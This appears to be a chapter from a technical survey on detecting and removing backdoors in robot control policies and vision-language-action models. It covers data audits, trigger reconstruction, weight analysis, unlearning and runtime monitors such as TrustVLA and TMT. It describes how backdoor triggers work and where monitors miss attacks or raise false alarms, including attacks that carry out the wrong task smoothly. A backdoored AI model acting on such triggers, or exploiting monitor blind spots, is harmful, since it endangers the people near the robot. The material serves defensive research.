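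The guarantee requires the trigger to lie entirely outside the safe subspace. When it did, Uddin and colleagues' defence recovered all of the reward lost to each of four attacks. When much of the trigger lay inside the subspace, as it did for three of the four attacks, the defence recovered at most 22%. A neural network trained to reconstruct clean observations recovered about 95% or more for all four attacks, but the theorem doesn't cover it. The defence also needs uncontaminated data to estimate the subspace. When 10% of the observations used for this came from attacked runs, recovery from one attack fell from 99.9% to zero.

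Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, found that the original defence failed at the Atari game Breakout when the trigger resembled normal observations. The defence also took several days to run, longer than training the agent. Projection can also remove useful detail, which may explain the defended agent's score of 212, mentioned earlier, at Breakout without a trigger. The undefended agent scored more than twice as much. Guo and Huang add that the defence covers only triggers added to an observation, not those that arise from another agent's behaviour.

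This assumption would be hard to meet for images from a robot's camera. A mug used as a trigger has edges, colours and shadows much like those of other objects on the table, so part of its image would probably lie inside the safe subspace.

Buyers who train their own policies can seek a guarantee about the training instead. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues) certifies policies trained by offline reinforcement learning when some of the recordings may be poisoned. The method divides the recordings among many policies, trains each one separately and combines their votes. A poisoned recording can affect only the policy trained on it, so if 35 of 50 policies vote to brake and 15 vote to accelerate, an attacker would need at least ten poisoned recordings to overturn the decision.

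The guarantee would fail if all 50 policies started from the same backdoored base model. Dividing the data also leaves each policy with much less to learn from. If the 320 clean episodes in the Lego study were split among 50 policies, each would get about six.

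## Can a backdoor be found in the data or the model, and removed?

A buyer who can't rule out a backdoor can still look for signs of one, first in the demonstrations, if the supplier provides them, and then in the trained policy. If the buyer finds any, they have to repair or replace the policy.

### Comparing the instruction with the movement

Many poisoned episodes pair an instruction with a movement that doesn't carry it out. Honest labelling mistakes do the same, as when someone labels a recording of a robot opening an oven "close the oven". *Auditing Instruction–Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (Holk, Takanami and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding such mistakes in a dataset whose labels are mostly right.

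The method treats each camera and the joint readings as separate sources. For each source, a neural network turns every recording into a list of numbers, so that similar recordings get similar lists. The method then finds the 30 recordings whose lists are closest to that of the recording being checked and counts their task labels, giving closer ones more weight. It also measures how far the recording's list is from the average list for each task. These two comparisons give a probability $p_m(y)$ that source $m$ shows task $y$.

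A blocked camera reveals little, so the method gives each source a weight $r_m$ that depends on how certain its answer is:

$$r_m=1-\frac{H(p_m)}{\log C},\qquad \log p(y)=\sum_m r_m\log p_m(y)+\text{constant}$$

$C$ is the number of tasks, and $H$ is the entropy, which is zero when one task is certain and $\log C$ when all are equally likely. Suppose a dataset has two tasks, picking up a bottle and putting it in a box. The probability of picking up is 90% based on the head camera, 70% based on the joint readings, and 50% based on the wrist camera, which is blocked. Their weights are 0.53, 0.12 and 0, and the combined probability is 78%. If the label says "place bottle in box", the method flags the episode and suggests the other label.

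Holk and colleagues gave 30% of the episodes in each dataset a wrong label. On the four LIBERO suites, the method's F1 score, which balances missed errors against false alarms, ranged from 89% to 100%. Every replacement label it suggested for a true error was correct. This was a fairly easy test, because the researchers used the same video comparison as the method to choose which labels to corrupt.

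On two real-robot datasets, where the labels were chosen at random, the F1 scores were 92% and 94%. In the larger one, with 2,980 episodes, the method found 99.2% of the wrong labels, and 99.9% of its alarms were correct. That implies about one false alarm among nearly 1,900 good episodes, few enough for a person to review even if only a handful of episodes were poisoned.

### Which poison would the audit catch?

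The study didn't test its method on poisoned data, so we can only infer how well it would work against an attacker. The method should work best when the recorded movement belongs to a different task in the same dataset, as in BackdoorVLA's poisoned episodes.

Other poisoned episodes contain little or no mismatch:

| Poisoned data from earlier chapters | Would the audit probably flag it? |
|---|---|
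| The user's instruction with another task's movements | Yes |
| A normal episode in which the gripper opens too early | Probably not, because most of the recording still fits the label |
| A trigger patch added to images, with every action left correct | No, because the behaviour is right |
| Video edited so that a cyclist disappears | No, because there is no instruction to compare |
| A trigger word paired with one fixed posture, in a single-task dataset | No, because there is no other task to suggest |

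The last row describes the Lego study. The audit picks from a fixed list of tasks, and that dataset had only one, so there were no alternatives to pick from. A simpler check might have worked, since an arm that holds one posture for a whole episode looks very different from one picking up a brick.

Whether to delete or relabel a flagged episode also depends on why its label is wrong. In one of the real-robot tests, deleting flagged episodes raised the trained policy's success rate from 73.8% to 78.8%, while relabelling them raised it to 90.0%. Relabelling kept useful examples of how to move. Deletion is safer for suspected poison, because relabelling would leave the attacker's movements and the trigger in the training data.

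### Reconstructing a trigger from the model

A buyer who receives only a finished model has no episodes to audit. One option is trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion, which searches for a small change to the input that forces the model to give a particular output. For an image classifier $f$ and a candidate label $t$, a typical search solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\,t\big)\big]+\lambda\,\lVert\delta\rVert$$

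where $\delta$ is the change and $x$ is a clean image. The first term is small when the changed images all get the label $t$, and the second keeps the change small. The defender repeats the search for every label. If most labels need a patch of about 400 pixels but "speed limit" needs only 20, the model probably has a backdoor that produces "speed limit".

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, tested this idea on a large scale in its TrojAI programme, which started in 2020. The organisers ran research teams' detectors on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes trigger reconstruction as arguably its most successful approach. The report scores detectors by AUC (the same measure as AUROC in the *PolicyGuard* study), on which guessing gets 0.5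 and a perfect detector gets 1. The best reconstruction methods scored between 0.86 and 0.93 in five rounds that tested image classifiers.

Clean models caused many of the false alarms. A classifier trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to associate grass with cows, so a patch of grass can act like a trigger that nobody planted. The searches were also slow, although one team cut the time by 62% to 99% by focusing on the most promising labels.

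### Why a movement is a harder target than a label

A traffic-sign classifier might have 100 labels, so the defender runs 100 searches, one for each label. OpenVLA chooses among 256 values for each of seven numbers, which gives about 7 × 10¹⁶ possible single movements, and an attack usually involves many movements in a row. The right movement for picking up a knife also depends on where the arm and the knife are, so no single output defines the attack.

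The defender could search for any input that makes the task fail, but this would produce false alarms, because an adversarial patch like the one in *AttackVLA* can cause failure even in a model with no backdoor. The search might work better if the backdoor always causes the same harmful action, such as opening the gripper or moving to a fixed posture.

Methods for finding backdoors in image classifiers can work poorly on models with more complicated outputs. On TrojAI's object detectors, which find and label several things in one image, six reconstruction methods adapted from image classifiers had an average detection accuracy of 0.61, while one designed for object detectors reached 0.94. Language models presented a similar problem, and the most successful team searched for the attacker's planted reply instead of the trigger. Given the first word of that reply, a backdoored model tended to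 complete it even without the trigger. The method had a perfect AUC in a round with 12 models, but in a later round with different language models, no team's detector reached an AUC of 0.6.

Unreliable backdoors can also be harder to find. When the TrojAI evaluators tried the four best language-model detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time, the worst result was close to guessing. Less reliable triggers made little difference for models that answered questions about a text. Many of the robot backdoors in earlier chapters worked only about half the time on hardware, so scanners may do worse on them than in tests on highly reliable backdoors.

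Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Betrays*, applied two reconstruction-based defences, UNICORN and BTI-DBF(P), to backdoored VLAs. They used OpenVLA and DexGraspVLA, a policy for robot hands, on four real-robot tasks such as lifting a cube. The trigger was a checkerboard that filled 10% of the camera's view, and an attack succeeded if the robot performed the attacker's unsafe action. These are averages over both models and all four tasks, with 30 trials of each combination:

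| Defence | Task success without the trigger | Attack success with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 93% |
| UNICORN | 75% | 71% |
| BTI-DBF(P), which also fine-tunes the model | 77% | 58% |

Both defences made the robot worse at its job and still left the attack working more than half the time. Stopping the attack didn't necessarily return the robot to its task. On DexGraspVLA, the robot performed the correct action in only 8% of triggered trials with UNICORN and 18% with BTI-DBF(P). Li and colleagues measured how well the defences blocked the attack, so their results don't show how often either one would wrongly flag a clean VLA as backdoored.

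### Traces in the weights

Weight analysis looks for traces of a backdoor in the model's weights, without running the model. In one simple version, the defender adds up the final-layer weights for each label. A backdoored classifier has to assign the attacker's label to almost any image that contains the trigger, which can make that label's total unusually large. This test doesn't apply directly to a policy like π0, which outputs continuous movements and has no separate set of final weights for each label.

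More general versions learn to recognize backdoors from examples. The defender collects many clean and backdoored models, describes each by statistics such as the spread of its weights, and trains a second model to tell the two groups apart. One TrojAI team found that even logistic regression, a very simple classifier, could do this well, with an AUC of 0.96 in one round of object detectors. In a later round with more varied datasets and designs, its AUC fell to 0.52, while trigger reconstruction scored 0.93.

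Comparing weights is harder when the models started from different random values, because the same neuron can be in a different position in each network. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for one group of small image classifiers. But it worsened results for some models that had started from the same pretrained weights, probably because their neurons were already in matching positions and sorting disrupted the match. Most VLAs are fine-tuned copies of a few base models, so comparing their weights without sorting might work better.

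### TrojAI's reinforcement-learning rounds

TrojAI's reinforcement-learning rounds came closest to testing robot policies. In the first round, a small agent crossed a grid to reach a goal, and a numerical change to its observations made it step into lava. The best detector had an AUC of 1.00. Later rounds used triggers that could occur in the environment, including the lava cross from Ashcraft and Karra's study.

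| Environment | Trigger | Models tested | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with random lava | Lava squares in the shape of a cross | 296 | 0.989 |
| Corridor with a memory task | Pattern of wall colours | 48 | 0.947 |
| Simulated wheeled robot | Other objects flanking or following the robot | 80 | 0.950 |

These averages cover only detectors that met the evaluators' performance threshold, so a typical submission did worse.

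The wheeled robot is the most relevant example here because its movements were continuous. It used simulated lidar to reach a green target while avoiding a red obstacle, but the backdoor trigger made it drive at the obstacle. The high AUC shows that backdoors can be detected in policies with continuous movement, at least in small ones.

One of the most successful methods measured how much an agent's choices changed when each part of its observation changed slightly. In the lava grid, seeing lava strongly discouraged a clean agent from stepping into it, but a backdoored agent lacked this aversion even when the trigger was absent. The method didn't need to find the trigger, although Reese and colleagues list its results under trigger reconstruction. Trained on agents in the first lava grid, it scored 0.98 in the second without adjustment.

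It's unclear how well this would work on a VLA. The agents were tiny, and the detectors were trained on many of them. The logistic-regression team had 238 models for the first lava round and 222 for the second. Training that many VLAs, many of them with deliberate backdoors, would be very expensive, and the detector might recognise only the kinds of backdoor it was trained on. TrojAI's detectors often did poorly on rounds other than the one they were built for, and weight analysis became less effective as models grew.

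Detectors were also less accurate on policies that performed better. In one of the wheeled robot's test environments, they correctly classified 84% of the policies that succeeded at least 98.5% of the time, compared with 94% of the others. This helps a careful attacker, who would want the policy to perform well.

### Why clean training may leave a backdoor alone

If a scan detects a possible backdoor, the buyer can try to repair the policy. The usual method is clean fine-tuning, which changes a weight only if that would reduce the policy's error on trusted demonstrations.

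Suppose a neuron's output $h(x)$ is zero unless the trigger is in view, and a weight $w$ passes that output on to the movement $y$. The training signal for the weight is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial w}=\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial y}\,h(x)$$

On clean data $h(x)$ is always zero, so the signal is zero and the weight stays as it was, however long the training lasts.

Real backdoors often use neurons that the network also needs for its task, so later training on clean data can disrupt them by accident. That may be why clean training nearly eliminated one of the attacks in Zhou and colleagues' test. It did little to stop the attack on the industrial arms, and some backdoors in robots and language models have survived it.

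Pruning removes neurons instead of adjusting them. Commonly, the defender runs clean inputs through the model, deletes the neurons that hardly respond, and fine-tunes what is left. This targets the kind of neuron in the example above. However, some of the deleted neurons may be important in rare situations, such as recovering after an object slips. A backdoor would also survive if it shared neurons that respond strongly to clean inputs.

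In one TrojAI test, a simple form of pruning reduced the attack success rate to 24% in backdoored traffic-sign classifiers, but it left unpoisoned classifiers only 51% accurate. A buyer who pruned every model as a precaution would therefore have ruined many good ones. Another method, which corrected the models' internal signals while they ran, left the unpoisoned classifiers 98% accurate.

The defender can also reset part of the network and train it again. One TrojAI team replaced the final layer with a fixed pattern and then fine-tuned the other layers on a small clean dataset. Another trained the model on random labels until it lost both its ability to do the task and the backdoor, then retrained it on the task. A robot version of the second method would need enough good demonstrations to restore the lost skill, and the policy might not recover abilities that those demonstrations don't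 cover.

To compare repairs, the TrojAI evaluators used a score that rewards both removing the attack and keeping the model useful:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

If a repair cuts the attack success rate (ASR) from 90% to 9% and lowers accuracy from 80% to 72%, the fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. But the evaluators could calculate fidelity only because they had planted the triggers themselves. Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor remains unsolved and that a defender can't be sure a repaired model is clean.

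### Removing the influence of chosen demonstrations

If an audit identifies the bad episodes after the policy has already learned from them, the owner could delete them and train again from a clean starting point, but retraining a large policy takes a lot of compute. Demonstration unlearning is meant to achieve the same result by editing the trained policy.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, tested whether such edits work. They trained policies on 130 demonstrations of a robot arm moving a cup, 30 of which taught it to release the cup in the wrong place. The policies made this error in ordinary use, so the experiment is only a partial guide to backdoors that need a trigger.

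They tried three edits. "Redirecting" trained the policy towards good movements at the point where the bad demonstrations went wrong. Gradient ascent made the bad movements less likely by reversing the usual training rule. Fine-tuning continued the policy's training on the 100 good demonstrations.

Li and colleagues compared each edited policy with policies retrained without the 30 bad demonstrations. They measured whether it produced similar movements in the same situations, allowing for normal differences between retrained policies, and tested whether an auditor could tell that it had learned from the bad demonstrations. A policy usually predicts movements from its own training data especially well, so a low error on the bad demonstrations suggests that it still retains what it learned from them. The last column of the table gives the auditor's AUC for ACT, the smaller of the two policies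 they tried on the real arm. The other was π0.5, a VLA with about 3 billion weights.

| Policy | ACT, successes | π0.5, successes | Auditor's AUC for ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 5/20 | 2/20 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuned | 9/20 | 18/20 | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent | 7/20 | 8/20 | 0.53–1.00, depending on the amount |
| Redirected | 18/20 | 17/20 | 1.00 |
| Retrained | 20/20 | 19/20 | 0.64 |

Redirecting nearly restored ACT's success rate, but the auditor could still recognise the bad demonstrations perfectly. The edit changed the policy's behaviour around the moment of release, which made up only 8.6% of the frames in those demonstrations. Near the end of the demonstrations, the edited policy's prediction error was still only about a fifth of a retrained policy's.

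Gradient ascent, by contrast, lowered the auditor's AUC to the level of a retrained policy with enough steps, but the robot still dropped or misplaced the cup in most runs. The edit also overshot, making the policy worse at predicting the bad demonstrations than one that had never seen them. The same amount of editing gave very different results on three policies trained in the same way, so an owner couldn't choose a safe amount in advance.

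As a final test, Li and colleagues retrained ACT 19 times without the bad demonstrations and compared each edited policy with the retrained ones. Every edited policy they checked was more unusual than all 19. If an edited policy were no different from a retrained one, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of this result. The test is useful for judging an editing method, but it would make little sense for a single robot, because an owner who can retrain the policy once doesn't need the edit.

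In the robot tests, the researchers ran the policies one after another instead of mixing the trials, so gradual changes in the equipment could have affected the comparison. The unedited π0.5 policy placed the cup correctly from two of the 20 starting positions, so a short test from only those positions would have missed its bad habit.

### What each check needs

The choice of check depends largely on what the supplier hands over.

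| Check or repair | Training data | Trusted clean model | Access to weights | Knowledge of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction audit | All of it, with mostly correct labels | No | No | No |
| Trigger reconstruction | Some clean inputs | Useful for setting the alarm level | Usually | No, but it needs assumptions about the trigger's form |
| Weight analysis | No | Usually many, plus backdoored examples | Yes | No |
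| Clean fine-tuning, pruning or resetting | Some clean demonstrations | No | Yes | Only to confirm that the repair worked |
| Demonstration unlearning | The bad episodes and good ones | A retrained policy, to verify the result | Yes | Only to confirm that a triggered behaviour has gone |

Someone who downloads a base model without its training data can't use the audit or demonstration unlearning on that data. They can still audit their own fine-tuning data, which would help against a dishonest contractor but not against a backdoor already in the base model.

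All of the repairs can be started without knowing the trigger, but an owner who doesn't know it can't tell whether a repair has worked. Anyone who catches a robot misbehaving should therefore save the camera images, instruction and joint readings from that run before changing the policy. They can replay those conditions after each repair, although a policy that passes this test could still have a second backdoor with a different trigger.

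## Can a monitor catch the backdoor as it acts?

A buyer who has searched the data and the weights without finding anything can still install a runtime monitor, software that watches the policy while it runs and can raise an alarm or stop the robot. The monitor doesn't have to find the trigger in advance, because an attacker has to present the trigger to use the backdoor, and the monitor only has to detect the effect. But it has to do so quickly, and it has to avoid false alarms during the thousands of runs in which nothing is wrong.

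### Learning what normal looks like

A monitor can examine the camera images, the policy's internal activity, the robot's movements, or some combination. On the industrial arms, for example, Zhang and colleagues used the policy's attention to decide which parts of the background to paint over.

Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes a monitor that examines only movements. Many policies predict more movements than the robot carries out before the next observation, so consecutive predictions overlap. If a policy predicts 16 movements and the robot uses eight, the next prediction covers the unused eight again. In familiar conditions the two predictions should roughly agree, whereas a confused policy may switch between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. The monitor adds up the disagreements over a run:

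$$\eta=\sum_i D(p_i,\;p'_{i+1})$$

Here $p_i$ is the range of movements predicted at query $i$ for the shared period, $p'_{i+1}$ is the next query's prediction for the same period, and $D$ measures how far apart they are. Agia records successful runs and sets the alarm threshold at a score that, say, 95% of them stay below. About 5% of similar runs will then cause a false alarm.

This procedure needs no examples of failure, which makes it suitable for backdoors. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't record triggered runs, and a monitor trained on one known attack might recognise only that attack. The defender therefore runs the suspect policy in conditions where the trigger is presumably absent and treats whatever happens as normal. (One exception is *Plan2Cleanse* (2026), a detector for reinforcement-learning agents that needs no clean data.)

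The threshold is reliable only if the robot's later work resembles the recorded runs. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that predicts ordinary failures from a VLA's internal activity. The tests used a real arm that faced new objects, clutter and different lighting. With π0 as the policy, the monitor's F1 score averaged 0.41 over a range of thresholds. Adding altered scenes and instructions to the monitor's training and calibration data raised the score to 0.54, still below the 0.73 that flagging every run would have scored. Backdoor monitors set their thresholds in much the same way, so they are likely to have the same weakness.

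### Finding the trigger and filling it in

TrustVLA, a monitor that Fu and colleagues published in July 2026, examines the policy's internal activity and is designed to keep the robot working after an alarm. It doesn't retrain the policy, but it needs access to the policy's internal layers.

OpenVLA divides a camera image into a 16 by 16 grid of patches and computes features for each patch at every layer. TrustVLA passes these features through the model's output layer, which gives a score for each of the $V$ items in its vocabulary. It turns the scores into positive amounts of "evidence" and calculates an uncertainty for each patch:

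$$\text{EU}=\frac{V}{S+V},\qquad S=V+\text{total evidence}$$

With no evidence, the uncertainty is 0.5. If the total evidence is eight times $V$, the uncertainty is 0.1. In a clean run, the uncertainty varies across the image because some patches show a cup and others show bare table. When the researchers presented the trigger, the uncertainty became nearly the same across the image in the later layers but varied more than usual in the earliest layers.

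TrustVLA combines these signs, along with a measure of how evidence builds up through the layers, into one risk score. If the score exceeds a threshold set on clean runs, the monitor looks for the cause:

1. It picks out patches that receive more attention in the late layers than in the network as a whole.
2. It masks small groups of them, covering at most about 6% of the image, and recalculates the risk score each time.
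3. If masking a group brings the score back to normal, it fills in that region to match its surroundings and gives the repaired image to the policy.
4. If no group does, it stops the robot.

The masking test matters because a policy also attends closely to the object it is about to pick up. Covering that object would make the robot fail but might not lower the risk score.

Fu and colleagues tested TrustVLA in the four LIBERO suites against *BadVLA*'s attack and INFUSE, the backdoor that Zhou and colleagues designed to survive a buyer's fine-tuning. For each attack, they ran 2,000 triggered and 2,000 clean rollouts. The monitor detected 1,989 of the triggered rollouts for BadVLA and all 2,000 for INFUSE, with no false alarms in the clean ones. They also tried two versions of BadVLA trained to evade the monitor, and it detected all 50 triggered rollouts of each.

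The next table compares TrustVLA with other defences, using the share of clean success that the trigger still destroys, averaged over the four suites.

| Defence | BadVLA | INFUSE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Compressing every image | 100% | 100% |
| Resetting the most-changed weights | 99.9% | 60.1% |
| TrustVLA | 7.0% | 2.2% |

The weight reset compares the suspect policy with a clean base model and restores the 20% of the policy's modules that changed most. Its average is 60.1%, but results range from 20.9% in the Spatial suite to 98.9% in the Goal suite. It also requires a base model that the buyer trusts. Pruning did even worse. In the one complete test against INFUSE, the pruned policy failed all 500 clean runs.

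Most of TrustVLA's remaining failures come from repairing the image, not from detecting the trigger. In the Long suite, it detected every triggered BadVLA run, but the robot completed only 84.0% of its tasks, compared with 92.8% without the trigger. When the researchers gave the system the trigger's exact location, the figure rose to 91.6%. In a smaller test on the same suite, the failures occurred in two tasks that involved placing objects in cluttered scenes, where filling in the wrong patch can remove something the robot needs.

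On the real arm described in the first chapter, the trigger had cut success to 1 run in 30 on each task. TrustVLA raised it to 15 in 30 for moving strawberries and 24 in 30 for stacking blocks. Without the trigger, the same backdoored policy succeeded in 17 and 28 runs, so the defence recovered most of the lost successes. Fu and colleagues don't report how often it would interfere with clean runs on the arm.

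The monitor also needs enough clean data for calibration. In a separate test on recorded internal activity, it wrongly flagged 17% of other clean samples when calibrated on five clean samples, and 2.5% when calibrated on 40. Fu and colleagues limit their claims to triggers that occupy a small part of the image. They exclude trigger words, filters over the whole image, triggers that are part of an object the task requires, and big changes in working conditions.

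### Rebuilding the image

Five months earlier, Li and colleagues described a similar defence, called Bera, in *When Attention Betrays*. They found that attention in a backdoored policy's early layers looked much the same with and without the trigger, but in the deeper layers it moved from the task objects to the trigger. Three people worked on both studies, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

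Bera learns the average $\mu$ and the usual spread $\Sigma$ of the patch features from successful clean runs. It then scores each new patch, with features $b$, by its distance from normal:

$$s=(b-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(b-\mu)$$

If $b$ were a single number, $s$ would be its squared distance from the average, measured in standard deviations, so a patch three standard deviations away would score 9. Bera masks patches that both score high and attract unusual attention in the deeper layers. A small network then redraws the masked parts, and the policy acts on the new image.

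Bera cut the average attack success rate from 93% to about 7% in the real-robot tests described in the previous chapter, where the two trigger-reconstruction methods left more than half of the attacks working. Task success without the trigger fell only from 85% to 83%.

The defence prevented the attack more often than it restored the correct action. On DexGraspVLA, the robot performed the attacker's unsafe action in about 8% of triggered trials and the correct action in 74%. In the remaining 18% or so, it did neither. The main test also favoured the defence because the checkerboard trigger was so large. A small everyday object that suited the scene was harder to remove.

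### A robot that does the wrong thing well

*TMT*, published in October 2026, has the best comparison of backdoor monitors. It also introduces its own monitor, also called TMT, which calculates two scores each time the policy receives an observation. For one score, a neural network learns from clean runs which features normally enter the policy's main network, given the features from the previous observation. The score is high when the features don't fit that pattern.

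The other score measures how the features change inside the policy. A second network learns to predict the change from one layer to the next, and the score is the size of its error. Leaving out the averaging, this is

$$s=\left\lVert g(H_\ell)-\frac{H_{\ell+1}-H_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}\right\rVert^2$$

where $H_\ell$ is the set of features at layer $\ell$, $\sigma_\ell$ is the usual size of the change, and $g$ is the network's prediction. The monitor raises an alarm if either score passes its threshold.

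The researchers fitted each monitor to clean runs from three tasks in LIBERO's Long suite and tested it on the other seven. They used three attacks. BadVLA makes the task fail, GoBA makes the arm move an object the attacker chose, and DropVLA opens the gripper. Each cell below gives the detection rate, then the false alarm rate. RND, ReDiffuser and FIPER are adapted from methods for detecting anomalies or ordinary failures.

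| Monitor | BadVLA | GoBA | DropVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustVLA | 100% / 0.6% | 18.0% / 50.9% | 0.4% / 0.4% |
| RND | 1.4% / 8.6% | 0.6% / 37.4% | 16.8% / 30.4% |
| ReDiffuser | 100% / 4.0% | 15.1% / 0.3% | 22.8% / 0% |
| FIPER | 0% / 1.7% | 5.1% / 1.1% | 26.0% / 0% |
| TMT | 100% / 0.6% | 83.4% / 8.6% | 73.6% / 0% |

TrustVLA's near-perfect record does not carry over to GoBA, where the monitor flagged clean runs almost three times as often as triggered ones. Unfamiliar tasks were only part of the problem, because it still detected just 18.6% of GoBA runs, with 22.2% false alarms, when the researchers gave it clean runs from every task. GoBA's trigger is a physical object, one of the kinds of trigger that Fu and colleagues set out to cover.

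The difference between the attacks probably explains the result. *BadVLA*'s attack leaves obvious signs in both the policy's features and the arm's movements. A policy poisoned by GoBA was trained on good demonstrations of a different task, so it approaches, grips and carries the box smoothly, using movements that also occur in normal work. Only the choice of object is wrong, and the movements alone don't show which object the user wanted.

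Agia makes a similar distinction between ordinary failures. A robot that jitters or keeps changing course is noticeable almost at once, but one that moves steadily and puts an object in the wrong place looks normal until someone compares the result with the task. His system adds a second monitor, a vision-language model that watches a video of the run and judges whether the robot is making progress. Together, the two monitors detected more than 97% of failures in his tests, which did not include backdoors.

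TMT's own 83% depends on the monitor having already caught the backdoor once. The second score covers only one pair of neighbouring layers, which the monitor selects after it has flagged a suspicious run on a familiar task, and the tests on unfamiliar tasks begin after this step. Without the second score, TMT detected only 0.57% of GoBA runs on unfamiliar tasks. It would probably catch a first attack on a familiar task, where the first score alone detected 95.4% of GoBA runs, but would probably miss one on a new task.

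This also gives TMT an advantage in the comparison, since the researchers fitted the other monitors using clean runs only. They adapted the rival methods themselves, and TrustVLA might have performed better if its own developers had done so. They also call the comparison post hoc, meaning that they did not fix the analysis in advance. An independent team would need to repeat the comparison to confirm the exact ranking, although careless adaptation would not easily explain a gap between 100% and 18% for the same monitor.

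TMT's lead also varied with the policy under attack. On π0.5, TMT detected 87.7% of GoBA runs with no false alarms, while FIPER detected 86.7% with an 8% false-alarm rate.

The researchers then tried GoBA on a real WidowX arm, fitting the monitors to two tasks and testing them on two others, with 30 runs per task. TMT and RND both detected every triggered run without a false alarm, while TrustVLA detected none and wrongly flagged 8.3% of clean runs. RND examines only the robot's own state, such as its joint positions, and had detected almost none of the GoBA runs in simulation. Its success on the real arm suggests that the attacker's task may have taken the arm into positions that the clean tasks didn't use, which would make the test fairly easy. Sixty clean runs without a false alarm rule out only false-alarm rates above about 5%.

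### Comparing the robot's goal with the instruction

A monitor might do better against attacks like GoBA if it inferred the robot's goal and compared it with the user's instruction. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) tested this idea in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, using an OpenVLA policy with no backdoor. They gave it instructions such as "do not put the bowl on the stove" in a simulated scene with ten possible tasks. The robot carried out the forbidden task in 95 of 120 runs. Two failure detectors flagged only 7% and 21% of those runs, because the robot was successfully completing a task, even though it was the forbidden one.

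They also trained simple classifiers to read the robot's goal from the policy's internal activity, then changed the instruction partway through a run. The goal monitor raised an alarm 88% of the time when the robot didn't follow the new instruction and 13% of the time when it did. A version that used only the camera images and the written instruction worked about as well. It could be especially useful against backdoors because it doesn't rely on the internal activity of a policy that an attacker may have altered.

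The method has not yet been shown to work on a backdoored robot. It chose from ten known goals in one scene, whereas an attacker can pick a goal that isn't on the list. The internal readings also tended to follow the words of the instruction. In the tests with forbidden tasks, the monitor flagged all 25 runs in which the robot stalled without doing anything wrong. If a backdoor changed what the robot did while the instruction stayed the same, the readings might still show the user's goal.

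### How many alarms would be real?

As with the plan checkers in an earlier chapter, false alarms can swamp real ones, because triggered runs are presumably very rare in daily use. If a share $q$ of runs contains the trigger, and the monitor has detection rate $d$ and false alarm rate $f$, the chance that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{triggered}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{d\,q}{d\,q+f\,(1-q)}$$

Suppose one run in 10,000 is triggered and the monitor performs as TMT did against GoBA on unfamiliar tasks, catching about 83% of triggered runs and wrongly flagging about 9% of clean ones. In a million runs, it would catch 83 of the 100 triggered runs and raise about 90,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 1,000 would be real. On a robot that did 100 runs a day, the monitor would raise about nine false alarms daily and catch a triggered run about once every four months.

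| Monitor and test | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Real alarms if 1 run in 10,000 is triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMT, GoBA, unfamiliar tasks | 83.4% | 8.6% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| TMT, GoBA, familiar tasks | 95.4% | 0.6% | About 1 in 64 |
| TrustVLA, BadVLA, Fu and colleagues' test | 99.5% | 0% (up to 0.15%) | 1 in 16 or better |

The last row uses the 3/n rule from the chapter on testing. Under that rule, a monitor that raises no alarms in 2,000 clean runs could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 0.15%. For half of all alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one clean run in 12,000. Showing this would take around 36,000 clean runs with no false alarms.

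Even if an attacker presented the trigger more often, in one run in 100, only about one in 12 of TMT's alarms on unfamiliar tasks would be real. Repeating a flagged run may not show whether the alarm was real, because an unfamiliar task that causes one false alarm may well cause another.

### Alarms that come too late

*TMT* measures delay as the number of policy queries between the trigger's appearance and the alarm. At each query, the policy receives a new observation. For BadVLA, the delay was zero, so the alarm can prevent even the first harmful movement if the robot waits for the monitor before moving. For GoBA on unfamiliar tasks, the delay averaged 0.28 queries, which leaves plenty of time to intervene before the arm has carried anything away.

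The average delay for DropVLA was 5.68 queries. At three policy queries a second, the alarm would take almost two seconds. The original attack opened the gripper within 0.05 seconds of the trigger, and an object dropped from one metre lands in less than half a second. A run could therefore count as detected even if the alarm came after the object had hit the floor. FIPER's average delay for the same attack was 49 queries. Both averages include only runs in which the monitor raised an alarm when the trigger appeared or later, so they leave out the runs it missed.

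A trigger that appears partway through an action chunk doesn't put the backdoor ahead of the monitor, because the policy and the monitor both have to wait for the next query.

Waiting for the monitor also slows the robot down. In Fu and colleagues' clean runs, each policy call took a little over 100 milliseconds, and TrustVLA added an average of 6 to 21 milliseconds, which is tolerable for a tabletop arm. Two older methods were too slow for TMT's real-arm trial because they run the policy on many altered copies of every image.

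### When stopping is dangerous

In *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection in VLAs, an alarm leads either to the robot abandoning the task or to a person taking over. Abandoning the task does little harm when an arm is moving foam blocks behind a fence. But an arm that freezes while holding a pan over a stove may start a fire, and a car that stops in the fast lane may be hit from behind. A walking robot can fall if its motors stop mid-stride. Handing control to a person takes time, and the person may have been doing something else.

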